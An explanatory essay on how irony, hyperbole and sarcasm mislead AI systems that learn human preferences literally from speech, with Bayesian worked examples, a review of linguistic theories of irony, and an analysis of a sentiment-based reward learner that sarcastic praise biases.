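# Irony, hyperbole and sarcasm in learning human preferences from language

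## What does it mean to take a statement of preference literally?

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants, and how strongly, from what the person says or does. Designers of robots, chat assistants and other AI systems rely on it because hardly anyone can write out everything they want in advance. Speech is the easiest evidence for people to give, and the simplest way to learn from it is to assume that people mean exactly what they say, but they often exaggerate, joke, or praise things to complain about them.

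Suppose a household robot takes everything its owner says literally. When the owner says "I like the window open", the robot is right to conclude that the owner likes it open. When the owner says "I would kill for a coffee", the owner wants a coffee, probably soon and more than usual, but the literal meaning is that the owner values a coffee above a human life. When the robot drops a cup and the owner says "Great job", the owner wanted the cup in one piece, but the remark is literally praise. A robot that learns from praise will therefore learn to repeat what it just did, including breaking the cup.

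Researchers are already building robots that turn what people say into rules or settings, which don't record the speaker's tone. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a kitchen and home robot whose language model questions the user, then condenses the conversation into a numbered list of rules modeled on "Always serve drinks cold, never hot." In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis watch an assistive robot do a task and comment in their own words, and a language model turns the transcript into fixed settings, such as low, medium or high speed.

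The usual way to write down a person's wants is a reward function, a numerical description of how much the person values each outcome or feature of an outcome. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define it over trajectories, meaning whole courses of robot behaviour: each trajectory gets a number. For a language model, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a prompt and the model's response take the trajectory's place. Many papers simplify further and add up features. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, use the example of a novice learning which mushrooms to pick. Each mushroom *a* has a list of features φ(*a*), such as green or spotted, each marked 1 or 0, and its reward is

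$$R(a, w) = w^{\top}\phi(a)$$

which is the sum of the weights *w* of whatever features the mushroom has. For the household robot the features would be things like "window open", "coffee served" and "cup broken", and the owner's preferences would be the weights on them, say +1, +2 and −2. The robot never sees the weights and has to work them out from sentences.

### Exaggeration, irony, lies and mistakes

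Hyperbole is deliberate exaggeration that the speaker expects the listener to recognise. *Image Matters* (2023), which presents a collection of exaggerated posts and pictures, compares three posts about hot weather. "I'm dying of heat" is hyperbole. A post with real photographs reporting that five workers died of extreme heat is a plain statement. A post claiming that 100 billion workers died is, according to the paper, probably a lie. That is debatable, since nobody could expect readers to believe the figure, but the comparison shows that a statement can be far from the facts without being hyperbole.

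*Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* (Kao and Goodman, 2015) adopts a definition of verbal irony as an utterance whose apparent meaning is opposite in polarity to its intended meaning. The speaker uses positive words to express a negative view, or the reverse. Sarcasm is verbal irony that criticises or mocks a person or thing. *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children* gives the example of a cook who burns a chicken and is told, "Congratulations, perfect cooking!"

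*Sarcasm use in Turkish* notes that some researchers treat sarcasm and verbal irony as the same thing, some treat sarcasm as a type of irony, and others separate the two. Some also count hyperbole as irony, while *iSarcasm* (2019), a collection of tweets whose writers explained what they had meant, puts sarcasm, irony and overstatement in separate categories. Separating exaggeration from irony is useful for preference learning because exaggeration usually keeps the direction of a preference and inflates its strength, whereas irony usually reverses the direction. A robot that scaled down every preference it heard would interpret exaggeration better, but not irony.

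Whether a statement is ironic, hyperbolic or sarcastic depends on how its words relate to what the speaker means by them. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models*, illustrate this with a teenager who rolls their eyes at a parent and says "Nice T-shirt", meaning that the T-shirt is lousy. The same words would be sincere from an admirer and a lie from a kind friend who privately finds the T-shirt ugly.

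The friend and the teenager differ in what they hope the listener will believe. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the listener believe it. An ironic speaker also says something they believe to be false, but doesn't intend the listener to believe it. An ironic remark fails if the listener takes it as the speaker's real belief, which is what a liar needs the listener to do.

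In *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts*, Bosco and Gabbatore (2017) argue that a deceitful statement conflicts only with what the speaker privately knows, while an ironic one also conflicts with what the speaker and listener both know. The owner and the robot have both just watched the cup break, and this shared knowledge allows "Great job" to work as sarcasm. Keeping track of this extra piece of knowledge seems to make irony harder. The 120 children in the study, aged three to eight, did best with sincere remarks, less well with deceit and worst with irony.

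Irony and hyperbole can be hard to separate from lying, because speakers can use both to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with no girlfriend who tells a suspicious friend, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend", in an ironic tone, hoping the friend will conclude that he has one. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* distinguishes honest hyperbole, such as waiting "a million years" for a restaurant table, from a dishonest kind in which the emphasis need not match the truth. Somebody who claims to be desperate for the last coffee, for example, may only want to get it before a housemate does. Under the traditional definition of lying, the speaker must take the addressee for a person, so nobody can lie to a robot they regard as just a device. But they can still mislead it, which does the same damage to a preference learner as a lie would.

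Honest mistakes are a separate case. A guest who mixes up oolong with another tea and says "I like oolong" believes the words and wants the host to believe them. The literal-truth assumption is that a speaker's words, at face value, are true of what the speaker believes or wants. Here, the guest's words match what the guest believes but not what the guest will enjoy, so being able to detect irony would not help the host.

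### Bayes's rule and the literal listener

Most formal work on preference learning treats a remark as evidence and weighs it with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new information. Write *w* for a possible preference and *u* for the utterance. Then

$$P(w \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid w)\,P(w)}{P(u)}$$

The prior, *P*(*w*), is how probable the learner thought the preference was before hearing anything. The likelihood, *P*(*u* | *w*), is how probable it is that a person with that preference would say those words. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and dividing by *P*(*u*), the overall probability of hearing the words, gives the posterior, *P*(*w* | *u*), which is the learner's belief afterwards. Dividing by *P*(*u*) only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

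Suppose the robot thinks an open window could be worth anything from −2 to +2 to its owner, and its best guess is 0, meaning indifference. The owner says, sincerely, "I like the window open". The sentence is true if the value is above zero and false otherwise.

| Value of an open window | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the remark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
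| Prior × likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Posterior | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.3, and dividing each by 0.3 gives the bottom row. The robot's average estimate of the window's value rises from 0 to about 1.33. The value +1 remains twice as probable as +2 because the owner did not say how much they liked the window. When the owner speaks again, this posterior becomes the new prior. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, chain updates in this way for a flight-booking assistant. The assistant gradually learns a customer's tastes in airlines and prices from requests like "I'd like the JetBlue flight".

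A learner that fills in the likelihood row with ones and zeros, according to whether the words are true, is a literal listener. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, a guide to models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other, place this "naive" listener at the bottom of the whole structure. For preferences its rule is

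$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto T(u, w)\,P(w)$$

where *T*(*u*, *w*) is 1 if the utterance is true of the preference and 0 if it is false, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to", leaving out the final division. Sumers and colleagues use the same rule for their mushroom picker. The message "blue, −2" eliminates every set of weights in which blue is worth anything other than −2, and leaves the listener's beliefs about spots and other colours alone.

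The literal-truth assumption lies in those ones and zeros, which Bayes's rule does not require. They mean that someone who doesn't care for an open window never says they like one, and that everyone who does like it is equally ready to say so. A designer can loosen this assumption without changing the rest of the formula. To allow for jokes, lies and slips, a designer might assume that people who don't like the window open are one fiftieth as likely to say the sentence as people who do. The three zeros become 0.02, and the posterior probability that the owner doesn't like the window open is 0.014 divided by 0.314, or about 4.5 per cent. The change is slight if the remark is sincere. But a probability of 4.5 per cent can rise if the owner shuts the window each time the robot opens it, whereas a probability of zero would stay at zero through every later multiplication.

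A likelihood can also be soft and still be literal. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, study a learner that reduces each comment to a sentiment score ζ and a list **f** of the features that the comment is about. The likelihood is a bell curve:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^{\top} w,\ \sigma^2)$$

In words, the score should fall near the true value of those features, with a spread of σ. In their data, "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and "Not a good move" scores −10, and both apply to whatever the learner has just done. The spread allows for praise that is a little too warm or too cool, but not for praise that systematically means blame. If "Great job" gets a positive score after the cup breaks, the robot raises its estimate for everything in the episode, including the breakage. The formula for praise in Jeon and colleagues has the same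 consequence, because under it praise implies that what the robot did was worth at least as much as what the person had expected it to do.

### Why designers make the assumption

A literal listener is appealing partly because it needs to know only what sentences mean. It doesn't need a model of the owner's mood or sense of humour, or a record of what the owner and the robot have both just seen.

The assumption is also right most of the time. Gibbs (2000), in *Irony in talk among friends*, recorded 62 ten-minute conversations between college students and their friends and found irony, broadly defined as including hyperbole, understatement and rhetorical questions, in 8 per cent of conversational turns. Lies are not common either. Diary studies reviewed in *A few prolific liars in Japan* found that students told about two lies a day on average and other adults about one, and the paper argues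 that a few prolific liars raise those averages. People probably speak even more plainly in research tasks. In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, players earned points when the assistant picked the right flight, so they had little reason to be sarcastic.

The 8 per cent, though, is an average over everything that friends say to each other. The remarks that matter most for learning preferences are those that evaluate something, and much of the sarcasm probably occurs in those remarks, so the share among them could be well above 8 per cent. Nor can we infer from conversations between friends how often people are ironic with a machine.

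The last reason is closer to a necessity. Jeon and colleagues point out that a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, because rewards attach to the robot's behaviour. Their solution has two parts. First, a grounding function maps the sentence to the trajectories that fit it, here the ones that stay off the water. Second, they assume that people tend to choose sentences whose trajectories they value, with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a more reliable chooser. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same two-part scheme for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions.

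Without such a link, the learner cannot infer what the person prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function if there are no limits on what one may assume about how the person turns wants into actions. The short proof uses a person who would behave the same way whatever they wanted. Speech is behaviour too, so an owner might say "I like the window open" regardless of how they feel about windows. Every entry in the likelihood row is then the same, and the robot's posterior is the same as its prior, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot get from observation alone.

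Their result supports assuming some link between what people say and what they want, and literal truth is only the simplest such link. A robot could instead expect exaggeration about coffee and sarcasm about broken cups, but it would then need information that the words don't contain, about its owner and about what the two of them had just seen.

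## Why do cooperative speakers say things that are literally false?

When the owner says "Great job" over a broken cup, the words are false, and the owner expects the robot to notice. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known explanation of how such a remark can still be cooperative. He argued that people in conversation expect one another to follow certain maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paul Grice* sorts these maxims into four categories. Under three of them, speakers should say as much as the conversation requires and no more, be relevant, and be clear. The remaining category, Quality, includes the maxim "Try to make your contribution one that is true."

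Unlike a liar, an ironic speaker breaks the maxim of Quality openly, which lets the listener work out the meaning. The robot and its owner both saw the cup fall, so the owner can't mean the praise or expect the robot to believe it. If the owner is still trying to communicate, they must mean something different from the words but related to them. For irony, Grice took this to be the opposite of the words, here that the job was bad. He also treated hyperbole as an open breach of Quality, but its implied message can't be the opposite of the words, since somebody who says "I would kill for a coffee" doesn't mean that they can do without one.

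Grice's account suggests a simple rule for a literal listener, which is to count obviously false praise as blame. That rule would handle the broken cup correctly, but it doesn't explain why anyone would talk like this. Giora (1998), in *Irony*, a survey of the theories, reports the standard objection that a speaker who could state the message directly has no evident reason to say its opposite. "That was clumsy" is about as short as "Great job" and much harder to misunderstand. It would also tell a robot that has just watched the cup break nothing new. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, add that anyone who believes in a reversal rule must explain how the habit of saying the opposite arose in culture after culture, and how children acquire it.

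Some ironic remarks are literally true. Skalicky, in *Verbal Irony Processing*, imagines a friend in a cinema who is annoyed by a stranger's glowing phone and whispers, "I sure love it when people turn off their phones during a movie!", which the friend does. Sperber and Wilson discuss a mother who looks at her child's filthy room and says, "I love children who keep their rooms clean", which is also true. In their view, the occasion makes the remark ironic, because the room should have been clean enough for her to say it as praise.

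These cases matter for preference learning because the speaker really holds the stated preference. A literal learner infers it correctly, while a learner that reverses every ironic remark infers that the friend likes phones in cinemas and the mother likes mess. However, the literal learner misses the complaint, so it may not detect that somebody is violating the preference at that moment.

### Echo and pretence

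Sperber and Wilson's own explanation is that an ironic speaker echoes a thought to reject it, usually with some scorn. The thought may be something another person said, something the speaker attributes to another person, or a general norm or wish. When the owner says "Great job", they are probably echoing the general wish for jobs to go well, using words that would have been appropriate if this one had. But if a housemate had promised that morning that the robot would do a great job with the china, the owner could be echoing that promise and mocking the housemate.

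Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, explain the remark as acting. The owner plays "an injudicious person speaking to an uninitiated audience", here someone foolish enough to admire the work after watching a cup smash. The real listener is meant to recognise the pretense and the owner's attitude towards such a person. According to Giora, most ironic speakers play a Pollyanna, an overly optimistic person.

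Popa-Wyatt (2014) observes that both accounts treat irony as expressing an attitude but disagree about the target of that attitude. For Grice, a speaker who makes an ironic remark like "Great job" is judging the job. For Sperber and Wilson, the speaker is judging a thought about the job. For Clark and Gerrig, the speaker is judging the sort of person who would think the job was great, and anyone who would believe that person.

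If the owner is echoing a general wish, the words describe exactly what the owner wanted. A literal learner then correctly infers that the owner values great jobs but wrongly believes that this was one. If the owner is echoing a particular person, the words may describe what that person expected or wanted, and the listener may learn little about the owner from them. Sperber and Wilson give the example of a tennis player, John. Peter expects John to lose in the first round and Bill hopes he will, but John reaches the semi-final. Mary tells them, "John was certainly knocked out early." Bill wanted an early exit, but Mary may have wanted John to win, or she may not care about tennis and just enjoy seeing Peter and Bill proved wrong.

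On the pretence account, the speaker is playing a character, and the listener has to work out what makes that character ridiculous. Usually the character is pleased by something that would please no sensible person. The robot can infer from this that the owner isn't pleased, but it has less direct evidence of what the owner would have liked instead. That is easy to guess when a cup has been broken, but if the owner says "Lovely music" about a playlist the robot chose, they might want different music, lower volume or silence.

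Experiments have not settled which account is right. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, used a reading test to compare the echoic account with the traditional one. Only the echoic account predicts that readers need something earlier in the story for the speaker to echo. According to Giora's summary, an explicit source makes irony easier to identify and remember, though this test only partly supports that claim. Clark and Gerrig object that Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the satire that recommends eating poor children, has no traceable source to echo. Sperber and Wilson can reply that a general norm is always available to echo, but the more freely they use this reply, the harder their account is to disprove by experiment.

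*Where is the humor in verbal irony?* (Gibbs, Bryant and Colston, 2014) describes a later study by Colston and Gibbs that gives some support to both views. Readers saw "This one is really sharp" either in a story where a teacher picks up blunt scissors or in one where the teacher is talking about a bright student. Readers of the scissors story agreed more strongly that the teacher was pretending, that the remark referred to an earlier belief that the scissors should be sharp, and that it mocked this belief. The comparison made a difference easy to find, since the matching statement about pretence in the other story was that the teacher was pretending the student was a cutting instrument. Still, readers seem to find both pretence and an earlier expectation in the same ironic remark, so a robot should look for both.

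### What exaggeration is for

Popa-Wyatt argues in *Expressing affect with hyperbole and hyperbolic figures* that speakers use hyperbole for emphasis. The speaker exaggerates the gap between how things are and how people expected or wanted them to be, which lets the speaker express surprise, delight or annoyance at the real gap. Carston and Wearing (2015), in *Hyperbolic language and its relation to metaphor and irony*, similarly find that hyperbole combines a shift along a scale with an evaluation. They consider it fundamentally different from irony.

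Nouwen (2024), in *Meiosis and hyperbole as scalar phenomena*, turns the idea of a gap into a definition. A host invites 60 people to a party and expects 30, and 58 come. When the host worries that the party was a failure, a guest protests, "There were a hundred people in your living room." Write *n* for the expected number, *h* for the true number and *c* for the number in the words. The remark is hyperbole because

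$$n < h < c \qquad (30 < 58 < 100)$$

with a large distance between *h* and *c*. Now take a second host, who also expected 30 but got only 20, and who boasts about what a success it was. The guest can say the same sentence in a mocking tone, and the order changes:

$$h < n < c \qquad (20 < 30 < 100)$$

In hyperbole, the truth lies between the expectation and the words. In irony, the expectation lies between the truth and the words, so the words taken literally put the truth on the wrong side of the expectation. Both patterns also occur when the words fall below the expectation, as in "Nobody came".

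Nouwen avoids calling the second remark ironic, because irony has no agreed definition, and offers a test instead. The mocking guest, unlike the reassuring one, can add "... Not!" without spoiling the remark. "That was the best cake I've ever had ... Not!" likewise works only as an insult. The test can separate two readings of a sentence once somebody knows what each reading is, but a listener can't use it to work out which one the speaker meant.

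Nouwen's orderings carry over quite well to preferences. Suppose a robot and its owner both take the usual value of a coffee to be +2, and the owner says "I would kill for a coffee", which literally puts the value at, say, +1,000. If this is hyperbole, the true value today is above 2 and far below 1,000. If the owner says it sarcastically while pouring a bad cup down the sink, the true value is below 2. A learner that discards exaggerations as false therefore loses information about how much the owner wants something. The ordering doesn't determine where between 2 and 1,000 the true value lies, a problem that probabilistic models of hyperbole address. It also depends on a shared expectation of the usual value, which a robot new to the house doesn't have.

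Irony and hyperbole often occur together, as in "Oh, the greatest job in the history of cups." Sperber and Wilson accept that exaggerating the echoed thought makes it more obviously out of place. In an experiment with short scenarios, Kreuz and Roberts (1995) varied exaggeration independently of whether the remark was true, and found that exaggeration by itself sometimes suggested irony. So the same strong wording can signal that the owner wants something very much or doesn't want it at all.

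### What speakers say they are doing

Researchers have also asked people why they use figurative language. In *Why Do People Use Figurative Language?* (Roberts and Kreuz, 1994), each participant learned about one of eight figures of speech, including irony and hyperbole, made up three more examples of it, and listed as many reasons for using it as they could. Harris, Friel and Mickelson report in *Attribution of discourse goals for using concrete- and abstract-tenor metaphors and similes* (2005) that two judges sorted these reasons into 19 goals, agreeing 75 per cent of the time. The goals varied by figure of speech. For hyperbole, people very often gave "to emphasize" and "to clarify" as reasons, which fits Popa-Wyatt's view.

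These are people's theories about their own speech, though, and may be unreliable. In the same data, 33 per cent of participants who considered similes listed humour as a reason, and none of those who considered metaphors did. Adding "like" to a metaphor can turn it into a simile, so such a large difference is probably due partly to the task. Harris and colleagues call the task "metalinguistic" because participants were thinking about a category of speech rather than interpreting a remark.

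Cano Mora (2006), in *How to make a mountain out of a molehill*, studied hyperbole in real speech, using texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. She identified nine functions of hyperbole, including emphasis, evaluation, surprise, humour, simplification and polite de-emphasis. Someone who calls a friend's burnt dinner "the best meal of my life" may mainly be sparing the friend's feelings, and a robot that infers a preference for burnt dinners has misunderstood the remark.

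Researchers disagree about whether irony softens criticism or strengthens it. Giora reports work by Dews and Winner in which people judged "How terribly slow you are", said to the loser of a race, to be more aggressive than the ironic "How terribly fast you are". Dews and Winner argue that the positive words soften the criticism, and that negative words used to compliment a winner weaken the praise. Colston (1997) collected evidence that speakers use irony to strengthen condemnation, and argued that the earlier result could come from tone of voice, since the participants had heard the remarks spoken.

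An ironic complaint may sound milder than the preference behind it if Dews and Winner are right, or harsher if Colston is right. A robot that correctly interprets "Great job" as blame still can't tell whether its owner is slightly irritated or furious. Unlike an exaggeration, the remark contains no number that the robot could scale down.

Speakers may also choose irony because they can deny it later, or because it is fun. Gibbs and colleagues describe students who meet outside a packed coffee shop and tease two of the group about taking Latin. When one of them, David, says "So, you're fluent in Latin after a year", everyone laughs. Gibbs and colleagues argue that this laughter can signal friendship as well as amusement. The remark is very weak evidence about David's preferences, because it doesn't show whether he likes Latin. He says soon afterwards that two weeks of it have made him "a changed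 person".

A robot also can't rely on other listeners to show that a remark is sarcastic. In *Irony*, Giora and Attardo report an analysis of an hour's conversation among five Hebrew-speaking friends, who responded to the literal meaning of 75 per cent of sarcastic remarks. If the owner sarcastically says "Great job" and a housemate replies "Yes, give it a raise", a robot that takes both remarks literally will count two pieces of praise.

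### How common irony is, and which way it points

Gibbs counted hyperbole and understatement as irony, so friends must state the opposite of their preferences in fewer than 8 per cent of turns, the figure reported for irony as a whole. Conversation among friends also probably offers close to ideal conditions for irony.

Writers on irony generally agree that it more often uses praise to blame than blame to praise. Sperber and Wilson state that blame by apparent praise is much more common than the reverse, and Giora calls negatively worded irony rare, though neither gives counts. The echoic account predicts this pattern. General norms and wishes are nearly always positive, and a speaker can echo them at any time, so an ironic "Great job" works after any failure. An ironic "Terrible job" after a success usually has to echo a particular person's expectation that things would go badly.

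Giora describes an exception to the idea that irony echoes a thought. A couple walk through a rich neighbourhood full of Ferraris and Jaguars, and one of them says, "What a junkyard!" Nobody had predicted a junkyard, so it is hard to find the thought being echoed. In Giora's theory, irony indirectly negates what it states and lets the listener see how far the real situation is from a more desirable one. On this reading the speaker would prefer the junkyard, perhaps out of envy or dislike of luxury. If so, a robot that reversed the remark and concluded that the speaker loves expensive cars would get the preference wrong.

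Friendly teasing is a bigger complication. Gibbs and colleagues define jocularity as praise by blame, and Gibbs found it often enough to list it among the five main types of irony in the friends' conversations. *Irony and Thought* (Gibbs and Colston, 2023) gives the example of telling somebody who has just achieved an important goal, "You're such a total failure." Negative words used warmly may not be rare among close friends, and a household robot will mostly hear people who know each other well.

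Even if the asymmetry is real, that doesn't necessarily mean a robot should trust insults more than compliments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 100 ironic evaluations, 90 with positive words and 10 with negative words, along with 900 sincere positive remarks and 100 sincere negative ones. Then 90 of the 990 positive remarks are ironic, as are 10 of the 110 negative remarks, which is about 9 per cent in each case. A designer would need to count sincere remarks as well as ironic ones to know whether to doubt positive or negative remarks more.

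## How does a learner that takes words literally go wrong?

A robot that takes its owner's words literally can infer the opposite of what the owner prefers when the owner is sarcastic, and misjudge how strong the preference is when the owner exaggerates. If the robot also treats every remark as certainly true, a single false one can make it permanently rule out the owner's real preference. How bad each error gets depends on how the robot turns words into numbers.

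### A learner that worked

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers and colleagues paired up 208 online participants for a ten-level game. In each level, one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect some of the 20 coloured shapes in the corners. Each shape was worth between −10 and +10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. For one teacher, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. After each level, the teacher could type whatever they liked. The 104 pairs produced 1,040 messages.

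The researchers then wrote software to take the learner's place. It first works out what a message is about, and recognises three forms of feedback:

- Evaluative feedback, such as "Good job", is about what the learner has just done, so the software applies it to the features of the shapes collected.
- Imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", is about what the learner should have done, so the software applies it to the shapes in that corner.
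- Descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", names the features itself.

Teachers gave evaluative feedback in 63 per cent of levels, descriptive feedback in 34 per cent and imperative feedback in 6 per cent. Evaluative feedback, the most common form, is probably also the most open to sarcasm, because a phrase like "Good job" contains no information about what was good.

The software next uses a program called VADER to score how positive the message is. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built VADER by having ten people rate each of several thousand words from −4 to +4 without any context. "Good" got 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules adjust these ratings, but none covers sarcasm. Exclamation marks, capital letters and words like "extremely" change the strength, "but" gives more weight to whatever follows it, and a negation such as "not" flips the sign.

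Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the formula that turns the total rating *x* into a score between −1 and 1:

$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}$$

Sumers and colleagues multiply VADER's output by 30, a number they chose by trying different values. In "Not a good move", the negation turns the 1.9 for "good" into about −1.4, and the final score is −10. "Great job" scores about +19, even when it is a sarcastic comment on a broken cup. The capitals in "GREAT job" raise the score to about +21, although exaggerated wording can be a sign of irony. VADER's code also lists seven idioms with their own ratings, and "yeah right", at −2, is the only one that looks sarcastic. That entry wouldn't always help, because the learner splits messages at commas before scoring them, so VADER would receive the two words of "Yeah, right" separately.

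VADER was a reasonable choice at the time. Hutto and Gilbert found that it classified about 4,200 tweets as positive, negative or neutral more accurately than individual human raters did, scoring 0.96 against their 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the correct answers were the average ratings of 20 readers, not what the writers had meant, so VADER got credit for taking a sarcastic tweet literally if most readers did too.

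The last step is Bayesian linear regression, which estimates the feature values that best explain the scores. The learner starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 for each feature, which puts about 95 per cent of the probability between −10 and +10. It assumes that random noise in the scores has a variance of only ½. That is very little on a scale where ordinary praise scores +17, so the learner treats each comment as an accurate measurement. The researchers tuned this setting too, using a game in which players earned a bonus when the learner did well and had little reason to say the opposite of what they meant.

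Sumers and colleagues tested three versions of the software with 148 new participants, each of whom taught one version. Scores are percentages of the maximum points a player could earn.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| "Literal" | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| "Pragmatic" | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

All three versions learned from people typing freely, and the "pragmatic" one came close to human learners, even though the humans could see their points after each level. Despite its name, it only adds two fixed defaults to the literal version. If a message has no detectable sentiment, like "pink circles", the learner assumes a score of +15. It also marks down every feature the message doesn't concern, assuming that a cooperative teacher would have mentioned anything worth collecting. These defaults come from Grice's maxims about saying no more than necessary and being relevant, and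 neither covers open breaches of Quality. They could even make sarcasm more harmful, because after a sarcastic "Great job" the learner would not only raise its estimate of everything it had just done but also lower its estimate of everything else.

The neural network learned directly from the human games, so it could in principle have learned to recognise sarcasm if the teachers had used enough of it. However, its input included only the message and the shapes collected, not what the learner already believed about those shapes. The researchers also swapped colours and shapes in its training data, so that every shape was good for some teachers and bad for others. The network therefore had no way to learn that praise after a poor level is suspicious. Lin and colleagues' flight-booking assistant goes further by modelling how a speaker chooses words, but it learned this from players who also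 had little reason to be sarcastic.

Word lists like VADER's are now dated, but designers still use the sentiment of a comment to judge what came before it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers using a coding assistant at Google, has a language model rate the sentiment of each message that follows an answer, and uses the rating as a possible measure of the answer's quality. The language model often mistook pasted error messages for unhappiness, so the researchers had it rate only the text the programmers had written themselves. A language model can recognise some sarcasm that a word list can't, but when it misses a sarcastic "brilliant, thanks", a bad answer still gets a good mark. Some systems also train on users' replies, as *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does with ordinary conversations.

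### One sarcastic remark

Sumers and colleagues did not test sarcasm, so the following illustrative calculation uses their settings but is not one of their results. Suppose a robot breaks a cup, and the true value of a broken cup to its owner is −10. The owner says sarcastically, "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. For simplicity, "cup broken" is the only feature involved.

Write μ for the learner's current estimate, *v* for its variance, ζ for the new score and σ² for the noise variance. The new variance *v*′ and the new estimate μ′ are

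$$\frac{1}{v'} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu' = v'\left(\frac{\mu}{v} + \frac{\zeta}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The owner then drops the sarcasm and criticises two more breakages sincerely, each time with a remark that scores −10.

| Remark | Score | Estimated value of a broken cup | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 25 |
| Sarcastic praise | +17 | +16.7 | 0.49 |
| Sincere criticism | −10 | +3.5 | 0.25 |
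| Sincere criticism | −10 | −1.0 | 0.17 |

After the sarcastic remark, the learner assigns a 95 per cent probability to a broken cup being worth between about +15.3 and +18.0, which is more than any shape in the game is worth. After one sincere criticism, its estimate still implies that the owner likes broken cups. A second criticism brings the estimate below zero, but it takes 27 criticisms to bring it within one point of the truth. Without the sarcastic remark, a single criticism would have brought the estimate to −9.8.

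The variance falls by the same amount whether the praise is sincere or sarcastic, because the formula for *v*′ doesn't include the score ζ. A person who heard warm praise followed by two complaints about the same thing would probably become less sure of what the speaker wanted, but this learner's variance shrinks with every remark, however badly the remarks conflict. So a designer can't use the variance to decide when the robot should stop and ask a question.

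When a remark covers more than one feature, correcting one mistake can create another. Suppose the robot serves coffee and breaks a cup in the same episode, and the learner divides the sarcastic +17 equally between "coffee served" and "cup broken". Both estimates rise to about +16.3. The owner then says sincerely that they dislike broken cups, which scores −10. The estimate for "cup broken" drops to about −9.0, close to the truth, but "coffee served" jumps to about +39.8, because the learner still treats the earlier praise as sincere and can now explain it only by giving the coffee a very high value.

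### Why sarcasm doesn't average out

The learner's formula assumes that the errors in people's comments are random and average zero, so that with enough comments they cancel out. Ironic remarks don't behave like this, because the error depends on what the speaker really thinks. Suppose that a fraction *p* of an owner's remarks about something with true value *w* are ironic, and that each ironic remark expresses the opposite value with equal strength. The average score is then

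$$(1-p)\,w + p\,(-w) = (1-2p)\,w$$

If a broken cup is worth −10 and one remark in ten about it is ironic, the remarks' literal values will average −8. After 100 remarks, the learner will assign almost all its probability to values between −8.2 and −7.8. More remarks will narrow this range around −8 without moving it toward −10. If more than half the remarks are ironic, the estimate will have the wrong sign.

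A learner that takes irony literally can rank the owner's preferences wrongly, because people are more ironic about some things than others. Suppose the owner values late coffee at −4 and always complains about it plainly, but values a broken cup at −10 and is sarcastic in 40 per cent of their remarks about broken cups. The learner will correctly put late coffee at −4 but will put a broken cup at −2, so it will hurry with the coffee even if that means breaking cups. If the owner were equally ironic about everything, all the learner's estimates would shrink in the same proportion, and it would still rank the preferences correctly. An estimate of −8 instead of −10 might then not matter much.

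People seem to use praise to mean blame more often than the reverse, so most of these errors will probably make bad things look better than they are. Even if mock insults were just as common, the errors wouldn't cancel out, because friendly teasing would make the learner underrate things its owner likes, while sarcastic praise would make it overrate things its owner dislikes.

An owner who is watching the robot might limit the damage by noticing that it has misunderstood. Sumers and colleagues found that, over successive levels, teaching a learner live became more effective than replaying old messages, which suggests that teachers adapt to what the learner does. A person who sees the robot break another cup after "Great job" may well switch to plain speech, but they may also become more sarcastic. When human learners in the original game ignored the feedback, some teachers expressed frustration,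 and frustrated people are often sarcastic.

### Exaggerated strength

Exaggeration does less harm than sarcasm to a learner that only needs to know which of two things somebody prefers. If the owner says "I would kill for a coffee" and has no strong feelings about tea, a literal robot will bring coffee, which is what the owner wants. (A robot that relied on a word list could still get this wrong, since the list would probably count "kill" as negative.) Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves a person's preferences unchanged. So exaggerating everything tenfold would cause no trouble unless the robot had to weigh the owner's wishes against somebody else's.

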